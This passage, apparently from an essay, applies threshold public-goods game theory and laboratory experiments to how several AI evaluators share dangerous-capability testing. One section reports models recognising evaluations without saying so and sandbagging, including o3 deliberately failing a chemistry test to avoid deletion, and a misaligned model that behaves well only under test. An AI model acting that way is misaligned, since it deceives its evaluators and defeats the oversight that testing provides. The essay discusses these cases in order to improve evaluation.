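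Varian also considered the case where people move in turn and see what others have done. When reliability depends on the weakest link, the first person knows that the second will match their effort up to a point, so only the best equilibrium survives. When reliability depends on total effort, the first person may do nothing and leave the work to the second, so reliability is the same as when they move simultaneously, or worse. This suggests that specialists should show each other their progress early, while evaluators who could do each other's work may have reason to do less when they see others working.

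### Why a safety margin removes the incentive

Engineers often build in spare capacity to guard against failure. If six evaluators supply 20 weeks each and the threshold T is 100, any five of them are enough to meet it. Each evaluator could therefore withdraw while the others work, save $200,000 and lose nothing, so all six working is not an equilibrium.

Five evaluators working and one idle is an equilibrium, but the group has to settle who will be idle. Suppose they can't agree, and each evaluator works with the same probability. An evaluator's work then matters only if exactly four of the other five also work. With a private loss of $500,000, each evaluator works with a probability of about 84% in the best such equilibrium, and the group reaches 100 weeks about 75% of the time. If there were only five evaluators, they could all work and reach it every time. This illustrates Nöldeke and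 Peña's finding that larger groups can be less likely to succeed. The six-evaluator equilibrium is also fragile, because it would disappear if each share cost more than $204,800.

A margin seems more useful if evaluators sometimes fail to finish. If each of the first five has a 10% chance of failing, they reach 100 weeks only 59% of the time. A sixth evaluator that was certain to finish would raise this to 92%, which would be very valuable to the public. But the group would need its work to reach 100 weeks in only 33% of cases. Testing would therefore save the sixth evaluator $164,000 on average, less than the $200,000 cost, so it still wouldn't test.

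Outside help can cause similar trouble. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, three people have 4 each and a project needs 9. All three contribute, because two could raise only 8. Then a donor adds 2. Two contributors and the donor can now raise 10, so the third person has no reason to contribute. But each person's benefit is 4/11 of the total raised, so the other two would get back only about 3.6 for contributions of 4. They withdraw as well, and the project fails because of the donation.

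Evaluators with a fixed private loss would react less drastically. If a public institute did 20 of the 100 weeks, one of the five evaluators could drop out, but the other four would still have reason to finish. The total would still be 100 weeks, with the institute doing a fifth of the work. To get more than 100 weeks of testing, somebody would have to penalise each evaluator for missing its own 20 weeks, whatever the total.

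### Several evaluators looking for the same thing

Suppose all the evaluators look for the same capability and each has a 70% chance of finding it, independently of the others. One evaluator misses it 30% of the time, two both miss it 9% of the time, and all three miss it 2.7% of the time. No number of evaluators makes detection certain, so no evaluator is fully pivotal.

The condition now has to take account of how much difference an evaluator makes. Let Δ_i be the amount by which evaluator i's work reduces the chance of a miss, given what the others do. The evaluator has reason to test only if

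c·x_i ≤ ℓ_i·Δ_i

Δ_i is 1 for a pivotal evaluator in the threshold game, which gives the original condition. It is 0 for a sixth evaluator when five are enough. When searches overlap, Δ_i lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as more evaluators join.

In the next table, each evaluator loses $500,000 if the capability goes undetected, whether or not it took part in the testing. A miss costs the public $100 million on average.

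| Number testing | Chance of a miss | Saving to the last evaluator to join | Saving to the public from its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $350,000 | $70 million |
| 2 | 9% | $105,000 | $21 million |
| 3 | 2.7% | $31,500 | $6.3 million |
| 4 | 0.81% | $9,450 | $1.9 million |
| 5 | 0.24% | $2,835 | $567,000 |
| 6 | 0.07% | $851 | $170,000 |

If each suite of tests costs $200,000, the public would want five evaluators to test, but only one has enough incentive of its own to do so. In the threshold game, the same costs and losses were enough to sustain testing by all five.

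Even that one evaluator may not test, because each would rather leave the job to somebody else. If five evaluators can't agree on who will test and each tests with the same probability, that probability is about 19% in equilibrium. There is then a 36% chance that nobody tests, and the capability goes undetected about half the time. A single evaluator with nobody else to rely on would miss it only 30% of the time.

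Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, found a similar effect among people who can choose how carefully they look. Each member of a team watches independently for an error, and all are punished equally if everyone misses it. When another person joins, each member's own vigilance is less likely to matter, so everyone becomes less careful. The larger team is more reliable only if the effort of being more careful rises steeply enough: a 1% cut in a member's chance of missing the error must raise the effort needed for each further cut by more than 1%.

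If each extra week of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the rise is exactly 1%. A larger team is then no safer than a smaller one, because its members divide the same total amount of work.

Cheng was building on Scott Sagan's argument that extra guards may not make nuclear sites more secure. Bunn (2004) responded to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreeing that guards are unlike spare parts because they affect each other's performance. He thought the problem arose almost anywhere people decide how many staff to assign to a safety-critical task. It may also arise in financial auditing. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a theoretical model to show that a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence because it encourages free-riding.

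### Shared blind spots

The 70% example assumes that evaluators' misses are independent. At the other extreme, all the evaluators have the same blind spot, so five of them miss exactly what one would. This could happen if they all had black-box access and detecting the capability required looking inside the model. Δ_i is then zero for every evaluator after the first.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that some overlap of this kind is almost unavoidable when people use the same method, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of missing each fault in the easier half and a 50% chance of missing each fault in the harder half, so it misses 30% on average. Using it twice misses 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 13% instead of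 the 9% expected if the two uses were independent. Using it five times misses 1.6% instead of 0.24%. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating one method always does worse than it would if the uses were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

Two different methods can together do better than independence predicts if each is good at finding what the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment in which researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Of the students whose results they used, 27 checked the code for faults and 36 tested how the program behaved. In the second program, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while checkers missed it 15% of the time. On average, a checker missed 44% of that program's faults and a tester missed 49%.

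From these results, the researchers calculated that two checkers would miss 25% of the faults, two testers would miss 33%, and a checker paired with a tester would miss 18%. If misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 22%. The mixed pair's advantage was smaller for the first program, where it missed 20% and two checkers missed 24%.

In the second program, adding another checker to one already at work would cut the share of missed faults by 19 percentage points. Adding a tester instead would cut it by 26, even though a tester alone is slightly worse than a checker alone. The coverage an evaluator adds therefore depends on who else is testing. An evaluator with an unusual method also makes more difference to the result, so variety strengthens its incentive to test as well as improving the testing.

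Hiring separate organisations may not produce this variety. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once each version had passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

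The programs were very reliable individually, with six never failing and the worst succeeding 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers made the same mistake in comparing angles by their cosines, and more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

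Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, and both experiments used students and ordinary software, so their percentages don't carry over to AI evaluators. The reason for the shared mistakes probably still applies, because some problems are hard for everyone with similar training.

### Whether testing has a step

Repeated trials of a model don't have a sharp threshold like T. If a model shows a dangerous behaviour once in 100 attempts on average, 100 trials will miss it 37% of the time, 200 trials 13% and 300 trials 5%. One of the faults that Knight and Leveson describe caused 607 failures in a million cases, so an acceptance test of 200 cases had an 89% chance of missing it.

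Very rare failures may require more testing than anyone can complete. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods can't feasibly measure the reliability of software that lives depend on.

When the chance of a miss falls smoothly as testing increases, a small shortfall raises that chance only slightly, so an evaluator has little incentive to avoid one. Suppose one more week of testing costs $10,000 and reduces the chance of a miss by half a percentage point. An evaluator that would lose $500,000 from a miss would save only $2,500 on average by doing that week. It would stop testing well before the public would want it to.

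Peña and colleagues worked out how the shape of the curve affects groups in which people gradually switch to whatever strategy is doing better, when contributing always costs the same:

- If the benefit rises in a straight line and each person's own share of it is less than the cost, contributions die out.
- If each contributor adds less than the one before, as with overlapping searches, the group can settle into a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders.
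- If each contributor adds more than the one before, "everyone contributes" and "nobody contributes" can both be stable, as in a threshold game that needs every member.
- If the curve is S-shaped, so that contributions add more and more at first and then less and less, "nobody contributes" can be stable alongside a mixture of contributors and free-riders.

An S-shaped curve is perhaps the most realistic for a difficult new kind of test. Evaluators find little in the first weeks, while they build equipment and learn how the model behaves. They then make discoveries rapidly until the easy ones run out. The original condition may be a fair approximation if the middle part of the curve is steep. If it is shallow, the condition overstates what self-interest can achieve, and Δ_i is the quantity to estimate.

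A rule can create a step even if the testing has none. A developer might promise not to release a model until evaluators had completed every test on an agreed list. Leaving out any test would then delay the release, and the evaluator responsible might lose the developer's business. But the evaluators would have reason only to complete the list, which might not be enough to catch the capability.

### Hours are visible and coverage is not

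Other people can count an evaluator's hours and read its report, but they can't easily tell how much its tests would have caught. Suppose an evaluator has promised new tests that will take 20 weeks and cost $200,000. It could instead have junior staff run old automated tests for 20 weeks, at a cost of $60,000, and write a report of the same length.

If the evaluator did nothing, it would face the usual private loss of $500,000. But the old tests look like a full share of work, so outsiders would be less likely to trace a later disaster to it. If that cuts its private loss to $100,000, it has reason to do the work badly and save $140,000.

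Evaluators may not know the quality of their own work either. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers to estimate how reliable their programs were, those who answered gave figures from 75% to 100%. Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the million cases. Most of these programmers underestimated their programs, but an evaluator that overestimated its coverage could fall short of T without realising it.

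Overlap helps expose poor testing, despite its effect on incentives. If two evaluators search for the same capability and only one finds it, the other's miss is revealed before anyone is harmed. So an evaluator that did poor work would risk embarrassment whenever a competent rival tested the same model. A specialist with no rivals doesn't face this risk, so the evaluator whose work matters most may also be the hardest to check.

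In the railway experiment, the researchers planted the faults themselves, so they knew how many each person had missed. A developer could also measure quality this way, by giving evaluators a model in which it had hidden a dangerous capability and seeing which of them found it. This would measure only their ability to find things that somebody already knows how to hide, and evaluators that recognised the exercise might work harder than usual.

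## When nobody knows how much coverage is enough

So far, the five evaluators have known that they needed 100 weeks. Suppose instead that the true threshold, T, is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 weeks, and that they have agreed to supply all 150 to be safe. One of them considers doing a week less. Skipping that week would cause a failure only if T is above 149, which has a 1 in 100 chance, whereas it would be certain to cause one if T were known to be 150. A failure would cost the evaluator $500,000, so doing the week saves it $5,000 on average. The week costs $10,000, so the evaluator does better to skip it.

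Barrett made this argument about climate treaties and concluded that uncertainty about the threshold is very likely to turn the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma. It makes little difference whether extreme values of the threshold are fairly likely or very unlikely. Coordination might survive if the catastrophe is very severe, the range of possible thresholds is narrow and there are few countries, but he thought climate change didn't meet these conditions.

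Uncertainty can also make the group want more testing while each member does less. If misuse of the undetected capability would cost the public $1 billion and a shortfall makes it 10 percentage points more likely, each week of testing between 50 and 150 is worth $1 million to the public. The public would want all 150 weeks, 50 more than the average threshold, but no evaluator has a reason to do any.

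When the threshold is uncertain, contributing more isn't always better for the group. In the game with six players and €40 each, players who split a known threshold of €120 equally each keep €20. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) also considered a threshold that could be anything from €0 to €240 in steps of €20, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. The best total contribution then falls to €100, because players who have already given a lot have little left to protect. Even with perfect cooperation, each player can expect to keep only about €12.

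Uncertainty about the size of the harm has no such effect. Barrett showed that his results for a known threshold still hold if the average damage replaces the certain damage. An evaluator that would have an equal chance of losing $5 million or $15 million if it took the blame has the same incentive as one that would lose $10 million for certain. This assumes that the evaluator cares only about its average loss and that it has $15 million to lose, which a small non-profit may not.

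### The condition when every threshold in a range is equally likely

Let T be equally likely to take any value between T_min and T_max, and let each of n evaluators supply T_max/n, so that the group is certain to have done enough. Suppose one evaluator then cuts its share by y weeks. It saves c·y, and the chance of failure rises from zero to y/(T_max − T_min). The cut doesn't pay if

c·y ≤ ℓ·y/(T_max − T_min)

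The y cancels, leaving ℓ ≥ c·(T_max − T_min). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a condition of this form, but subtracted each unit's side benefit from its cost. In their game, a player who falls short saves €0.95 on each expensive unit, and each player loses €15 if the group misses the threshold. The "dividing line" is therefore 15/0.95, or 15.8 units. If the range of possible thresholds is narrower than that, full contribution is an equilibrium, and if it is wider, players do best to contribute nothing. Groups in their laboratory experiment behaved very differently on the two sides of this line.

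Their condition deals with small cuts. An evaluator whose share is larger than the whole range has another option, because it can cut so much that failure becomes certain. It might then as well do nothing, which saves c·T_max/n and costs it ℓ. To rule out both kinds of cut, the private loss must satisfy

ℓ ≥ c × max(T_max − T_min, T_max/n)

The table applies this to five evaluators who each pay $20,000 a week.

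| Possible values of T | Width of range (weeks) | Share of each evaluator (weeks) | Private loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | $400,000 |
| 95 to 105 | 10 | 21 | $420,000 |
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 22 | $440,000 |
| 85 to 115 | 30 | 23 | $600,000 |
| 75 to 125 | 50 | 25 | $1,000,000 |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 30 | $2,000,000 |

A little uncertainty does little harm, since the evaluators only have to do slightly larger shares of the testing. Once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 22 weeks, each additional week raises the private loss each evaluator needs by $20,000, and the number of evaluators no longer affects it. With a known threshold of 100 weeks, ten evaluators would need private losses of $200,000 each, half as much as five would. With a range of 50 to 150 weeks, they would need $2 million each, the same as five.

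When the range is too wide, the only equilibrium is that nobody does any testing. Every week in the range takes the same effort and is equally likely to be the decisive one, so if one week isn't worth doing, none is.

When evaluators differ, uncertainty about the threshold can lead some of them to drop out. Evaluator i will help only if ℓ_i/c_i is at least the width of the range of possible thresholds, and full coverage requires the limits of those who remain to add up to at least T_max. The five invented evaluators A to E had limits totalling 105 weeks, enough for a known threshold of 100. Suppose T could instead be anywhere from 97 to 103, a range of six weeks. E stands to lose only as much as five weeks of testing would cost it, so it drops out. The other four will supply at most 100 weeks, three short of the 103 needed to make the group safe, so full coverage is no longer an equilibrium.

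### When uncertainty increases contributions

McBride found that uncertainty can also help. In his yes-or-no game, a wider range of possible thresholds increases contributions if the good is valuable enough relative to the cost. A group of five that knows it needs three contributors can sustain exactly three. If the number needed is instead equally likely to be two, three or four, and four people contribute, each is pivotal only when the group needs all four, which happens a third of the time. Four people contributing is therefore an equilibrium if contributing costs each of them no more than a third of what the good is worth to them, and if it costs more, nobody contributes.

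Slight doubt about the threshold can also produce a safety margin in tester-weeks. Evaluators who know that T is 100 have no reason to supply more. But if T could be anywhere from 95 to 105 and each evaluator would lose at least $420,000, they can sustain 105.

A range with a few likely values is easier to deal with than one in which every value is equally likely. Suppose five evaluators think it equally likely that 60 weeks of testing are enough, because a capability appears with ordinary prompting, or that 100 are needed, because it appears only with special tools. Each week costs $10,000, and each evaluator loses $500,000 if testing falls short. If each supplies 20 weeks, an evaluator that withdraws saves $200,000 but creates a 50% chance of a shortfall, which costs it $250,000 on average, so it stays. If each supplies only 12 weeks, an evaluator that withdraws saves $120,000 but raises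 the chance of a shortfall from 50% to 100%, which again costs it $250,000 on average, so it also stays. No evaluator would add the missing 40 weeks alone, because they would cost $400,000 and avoid an average loss of only $250,000.

Both totals are equilibria, although the lower one costs each evaluator $370,000 on average, including its expected loss, and the higher one costs $200,000. *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern for a shared resource with two possible limits. A cautious and a dangerous equilibrium typically coexist, and when they do, everyone is better off in the cautious one if all users take equal shares. An evaluator that trusts its colleagues completely may therefore still end up in the dangerous equilibrium if they have all settled on the lower total.

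### A check of Barrett's figures

Barrett's numerical example seems to exaggerate the harm that slight uncertainty does. When the threshold is known to be 600, full effort by all 20 countries is an equilibrium only if the damage to each country is at least 420.5. When the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, his table lists the minimum damage as 8,703, but checking one country's choices directly gives a minimum damage of about 590.

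To be sure of avoiding the catastrophe, the countries must cut 610 in total, or 30.5 each. A country that cuts slightly less saves 30.5 per unit and loses a side benefit of 1, for a net gain of 29.5. Each missing unit also adds one twentieth to the chance of catastrophe, so if the damage is X, the expected loss is X/20 per unit. This loss is at least as large as the gain if X is at least 590. The country could also cut only 1, but damage of about 435 is enough to deter that. Barrett and Dannenberg's later condition also gives 590 if 30.5 is used as the unit cost.

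| Possible thresholds | Damage that makes certainty of avoidance best for the group | Damage needed for an equilibrium, in Barrett's table | Damage needed for an equilibrium, by direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 263 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

Except for the first, Barrett's figures in the third column are 20 times what his condition for a known threshold gives at the top of each range. This is more than a misprint, because he also writes that coordination requires N times as much damage under uncertainty. The last two figures for the group also differ from his, which are 113 and 153. His own equation for the best joint effort shows that, at those levels of damage, the countries would stop short of the top of the range. EconPapers, an index of economics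 research, lists no correction in its entry for the article.

Barrett's main conclusion holds when the range of possible thresholds is wide. With a known threshold, the damage needed for avoidance to be an equilibrium is about eight times the damage that makes avoidance worthwhile for the group. If the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650, it is about 40 times. But for a range of 590 to 610, it is 11 times, not the 158 that Barrett reported. Coordination can therefore withstand a little uncertainty about the threshold, as it can in the linear case.

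### Why testers don't know the threshold

A list of every dangerous capability would be a starting point for estimating T, but no such list exists. Developers disagree even about the main categories. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the capability levels at which three leading companies promise extra safeguards. For cyberattacks, OpenAI had two such levels, Google DeepMind had one, and Anthropic had none in its February 2026 policy, which dropped a category that its earlier policy had left unsettled.

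Even for a capability on everyone's list, the amount of testing needed depends on what people will later do with the model. A model that fails a task when given a simple request may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or software tools. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can train it further, remove its safeguards and build it into other systems. An evaluator would have to anticipate the best of these efforts to know it had tested enough, and some of the tools won't exist until after release.

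Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that can tell a test from real use may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

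Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, illustrate how much this could matter with a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If misaligned, it writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests without doing so, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised every test could write secure code in all 1,000 and insecure code afterwards. Passing would then leave the chance of misalignment unchanged. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. As with the cars, the argument doesn't require an AI model to have desires or understanding.

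For such a model, no number of weeks of ordinary testing would be enough, so T has no upper limit. The incentive also weakens because full coverage becomes less reliable. If full coverage missed the capability half the time, the extra chance of harm from a shortfall would fall from 10 percentage points to 5, and the private loss from $500,000 to $250,000. Better access could reverse some of this. O'Brien argues that evaluators who can examine a model's internals could use techniques that neutralise its awareness of being tested.

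The formula for an even spread makes the evaluators' position look better than it is, because they have no probabilities for T. Economists call this ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where people know the odds. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, contributions were especially low and erratic under ambiguity.

In some settings, people can rely on experience instead of knowing the threshold. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) considers people who draw water from a reservoir that seawater will ruin if the level drops too far. They don't know where that level is, but past use has done no damage, so the present rate must be safe. If that rate is valuable enough to the users, it is an equilibrium for all of them to keep to it. Diekert concluded that Barrett's sharp distinction between known and unknown thresholds doesn't hold once the game is repeated.

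Evaluators could likewise repeat the coverage they gave the last model, but each new model may have capabilities the last one lacked, whereas the reservoir refills to the same level every year. An uneventful release is also weak evidence that testing was sufficient, because the model may have had nothing dangerous to find.

### Replacing the threshold with an agreed standard

To create a testing standard, evaluators, developers or a government would choose a level of coverage, S, and attach a definite loss to missing it. Barrett joked about a more extreme version of this idea, saying that a Doomsday Machine would solve the climate problem if somebody programmed it to cause a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases.

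This could make the incentive much stronger. If testing costs $20,000 a week and the threshold is somewhere between 50 and 150 weeks, five evaluators must each stand to lose $2 million before they will together supply 150 weeks. Under a reliably checked standard of 150 weeks, a loss of $600,000 each would be enough, since that is what a 30-week share costs. The smaller loss is enough because falling one week short of the standard is certain to trigger it, whereas with an unknown threshold, one missing week triggers the loss only one time in 100. That loss could come through payments or the law.

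The 2°C limit on global warming is one such number. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) point out in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that governments adopted it in 2009 as the scientific view of where danger begins, but science has identified no such threshold at 2°C. The limit gives countries a shared target, but agreeing on it doesn't make 1.9°C of warming safe or cause sudden harm at 2.1°C.

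A testing standard would have the same gap. If S is 100 and T is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, evaluators who do all the required work still have a 50% chance of having done too little. Raising S to 120 would reduce that chance to 30%. Raising S to 150 would eliminate the risk only if T cannot exceed 150, which this example assumes but nobody knows about a real model.

A standard could reduce testing in some cases. Evaluators who would each lose $420,000 can sustain 105 weeks if they know that T is between 95 and 105. Suppose a government then sets the standard at 100, and an evaluator that meets it can no longer be blamed for a disaster. The last five weeks no longer benefit the evaluators, so they stop at 100, and the chance that they have done enough falls from 100% to 50%. A standard helps most where the existing incentive has failed. Where the incentive still works, the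 standard should be at least as high as the coverage that evaluators would supply without it, or should leave them open to blame for dangers they could have found.

A published list of tests would also be easier to prepare for. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones with software that boosts performance during common benchmarks. Developers could similarly tune models to the listed tests, and models might learn to recognise them. A standard could avoid some of these problems by specifying how much and what kind of testing to do, while letting evaluators design their own tests and keep them secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to confirm that an evaluator had complied.

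Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all developers, with a shared procedure for measuring them. The thresholds specify how dangerous a model may become before extra safeguards apply, not how many weeks of testing are enough, but a shared procedure would at least give evaluators the same task. They consider common thresholds feasible for cyberattacks, although their numbers there are still illustrative, and for AI that automates AI research. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

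## Laboratory experiments on threshold games

Economists have tested these predictions by paying students to play threshold games. The experimenters set the costs and losses, so they know whether the pivotal-shortfall condition holds, which nobody knows for real evaluators. When students knew the threshold and could exchange messages, most groups reached it, and several of those that failed did so because of one person.

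### Six players who could not talk

The six-player game with €40 each and a €120 target comes from an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. In their version, as Barrett describes it, players gave €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, couldn't communicate, and had a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money if the group fell short. Five of the ten groups reached €120.

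The condition held in this game, since an equal share was €20, well below the €36 a player could justify giving. Barrett thought the groups failed almost certainly because they couldn't talk, and so had no way to agree on the better equilibrium. He added that a similar experiment by Tavoni and colleagues confirmed that communication is important.

The sample of ten groups was small, but a larger experiment had similar results. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti report a rerun at the University of Nottingham in early 2023, with pounds instead of euros and again without communication. Thirty groups played the basic game. Most reached £120, but at least nine didn't.

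Of the 180 players in those groups, 65 gave less than an equal share of £20. Players who gave little in the first round tended to give little overall, and the others often made up the difference. This was nearly impossible in a group of six with four or five low contributors. One group with four low contributors succeeded because the other two players gave £28 and £40. The player who gave £40 gave away everything, although self-interest could justify giving at most £36. The four low contributors kept an average of at most £27 each.

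Milinski and Innocenti call the low contributors "extortioners" because they leave others to choose between paying more and losing everything. The label seems too strong for somebody who gave £18. They also found more of these players in failed groups, but this is partly arithmetic, since six people can't fall short of £120 unless at least one gives less than £20. Individual players behaved consistently from the first round onwards, which is better evidence that some people give little whatever the others do.

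About the same proportion of groups reached the final target in two further conditions, also with 30 groups each, that added penalties for falling behind schedule. Every member of a group lost money if the group was behind after rounds 2, 4, 6 or 8. The penalty was £1 each time in one condition and rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16 in the other. Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, because the money counted towards the £120. Yet only nine groups met all four deadlines under the fixed penalty and 12 under the rising one.

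These penalties fell equally on everyone in the group, so a low contributor still did better than a generous one. If evaluators behaved similarly, interim deadlines with a shared penalty would do little to make a reluctant evaluator work.

### Pledges and a known threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

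Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding. The players had five practice rounds, each with different partners, and then played once for money. The instructions didn't mention climate change.

An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who bought none would save the €6 but miss out on €0.75 in side benefits, a net saving of €5.25. That is well under the €15 loss, so the condition held. If everyone bought 15 chips, each player would finish with €32.50, including €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. If nobody bought any, each would finish with €16.

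Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In a second treatment, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. The difference is too small to suggest that an uncertain loss helps, but the result fits Barrett's prediction that this kind of uncertainty does no harm. In both treatments, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

Each of the two failures came from a single player who bought far fewer chips than promised. The lower of the two groups' totals was 136 chips, about what would remain if nine players bought 15 each and the tenth bought almost none. A player who dropped from 15 chips to none would save €5.25 but lose €15, finishing €9.75 worse off. The other nine would also lose €15 each, bringing the group's total loss to €150.

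According to the theory, a player who expects to be pivotal shouldn't do this. The two players may have expected the others to buy extra, with some reason, since a third of the players in this treatment said they had chosen their contribution mainly for safety or to make up for chips that might be missing. Buying nothing has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks there is more than a 65% chance that the others will cover the gap. But the highest total in any of the 20 groups with a known threshold was 161, so none could have lost 15 chips and still reached 150. The two players may also have misunderstood the game, or not cared.

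Smaller cuts would often not have caused a failure. In the treatment with an uncertain loss, every group finished with between 2 and 11 chips to spare, so any player who had bought more than 11 chips could have bought two fewer and saved €1.90 without causing a failure. The spare chips protected groups from a careless member, but they also gave each member a reason to buy less.

Two of the 200 players deserted, a rate of 1%. If each of five evaluators had a 1% chance of deserting and nobody could cover for a missing share, the group would succeed 95% of the time. But two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, in which case the group would succeed only 83% of the time.

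### What happened when the threshold was uncertain

In Barrett and Dannenberg's other two treatments, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. After the players had bought their chips, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to set the threshold.

| | Known threshold, known loss | Known threshold, uncertain loss | Uncertain threshold, known loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
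| Average proposal for the group | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average chips bought by the group | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Lowest and highest group totals | 136–159 | 152–161 | 55–107 | 44–120 |
| Groups certain to avoid the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Players who trusted the others' pledges at least somewhat | 90% | 91% | 33% | 35% |

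Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip reduced the chance of a loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. An expensive chip cost €0.95 after its side benefit. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of success. The other four had at least an 80% chance of failing, and all of them failed. If everyone had bought 20 chips, each player would have finished with €30. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, players finished with at most about €19 on average.

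The theory predicts that nobody will buy any chips in these treatments. About 30% of players did buy none, but a slightly larger share bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. A cheap chip cost its buyer only €0.05 after the side benefit and brought the group €0.50 in total. Many students were willing to make a small sacrifice for the group, but few would make a large one. Evaluators whose private losses are too low might likewise run the automated tests they already have and leave the expensive new ones to somebody else.

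Players made pledges for a different purpose when the threshold was uncertain. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, 82% of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, and two thirds said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. In every treatment, between 81% and 89% of the students told Barrett and Dannenberg that they trusted others in general, at least somewhat. They distrusted the pledges because they could see that keeping one wasn't in a player's financial interest.

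Game theorists call a promise self-committing if the person who makes it gains by keeping it once others believe it. When the pivotal-shortfall condition holds, an evaluator's pledge to do its share is self-committing, provided it expects the others to do theirs. Evaluators could then use pledges to settle on full coverage. If the condition fails, an evaluator gains by doing less than it pledged once the others believe the pledge.

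In their 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrower than the dividing line of 15.8 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, a range of 20, no group had any chance of avoiding the loss.

This suggests that research into how much testing is enough could bring no visible benefit for a long time and then a large one. If five evaluators each pay $20,000 per week of testing and would each lose $500,000 from a shortfall, the dividing line is a 25-week range of possible thresholds. Narrowing the range from 100 weeks to 50 would still leave them with no reason to test, but narrowing it to 20 could make full coverage an equilibrium.

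### Unknown odds and the importance of the first round

Dannenberg and colleagues let players in the six-player game propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds. When the threshold was known to be €120, all ten groups reached it, and seven gave exactly €120. In the 2008 experiment, which didn't allow messages, only half of the groups succeeded. The comparison supports Barrett's explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because the later experiment used different students and replaced the gamble with a sure loss of 90%.

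Two further treatments used the 13 possible thresholds from €0 to €240. In the first, all were equally likely. In the second, a student in another room, without knowing why, filled in a grid that decided how many of the 52 balls in a bag would carry each value. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds until somebody opened the bag.

| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
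|---|---|---|---|
| Average given by the group in the first round | €11.80 | €11.60 | €10.60 |
| Average given by the group in all ten rounds | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest group totals | €120–€126 | €58–€122 | €26–€118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups with known odds gave an average of €101, almost exactly the total that would be best for the group. Dannenberg and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players who made a single decision would give at most €40 in total. If all six players gave €20, for example, a player who gave nothing instead would raise their own expected payoff from €11.70 to €20.60.

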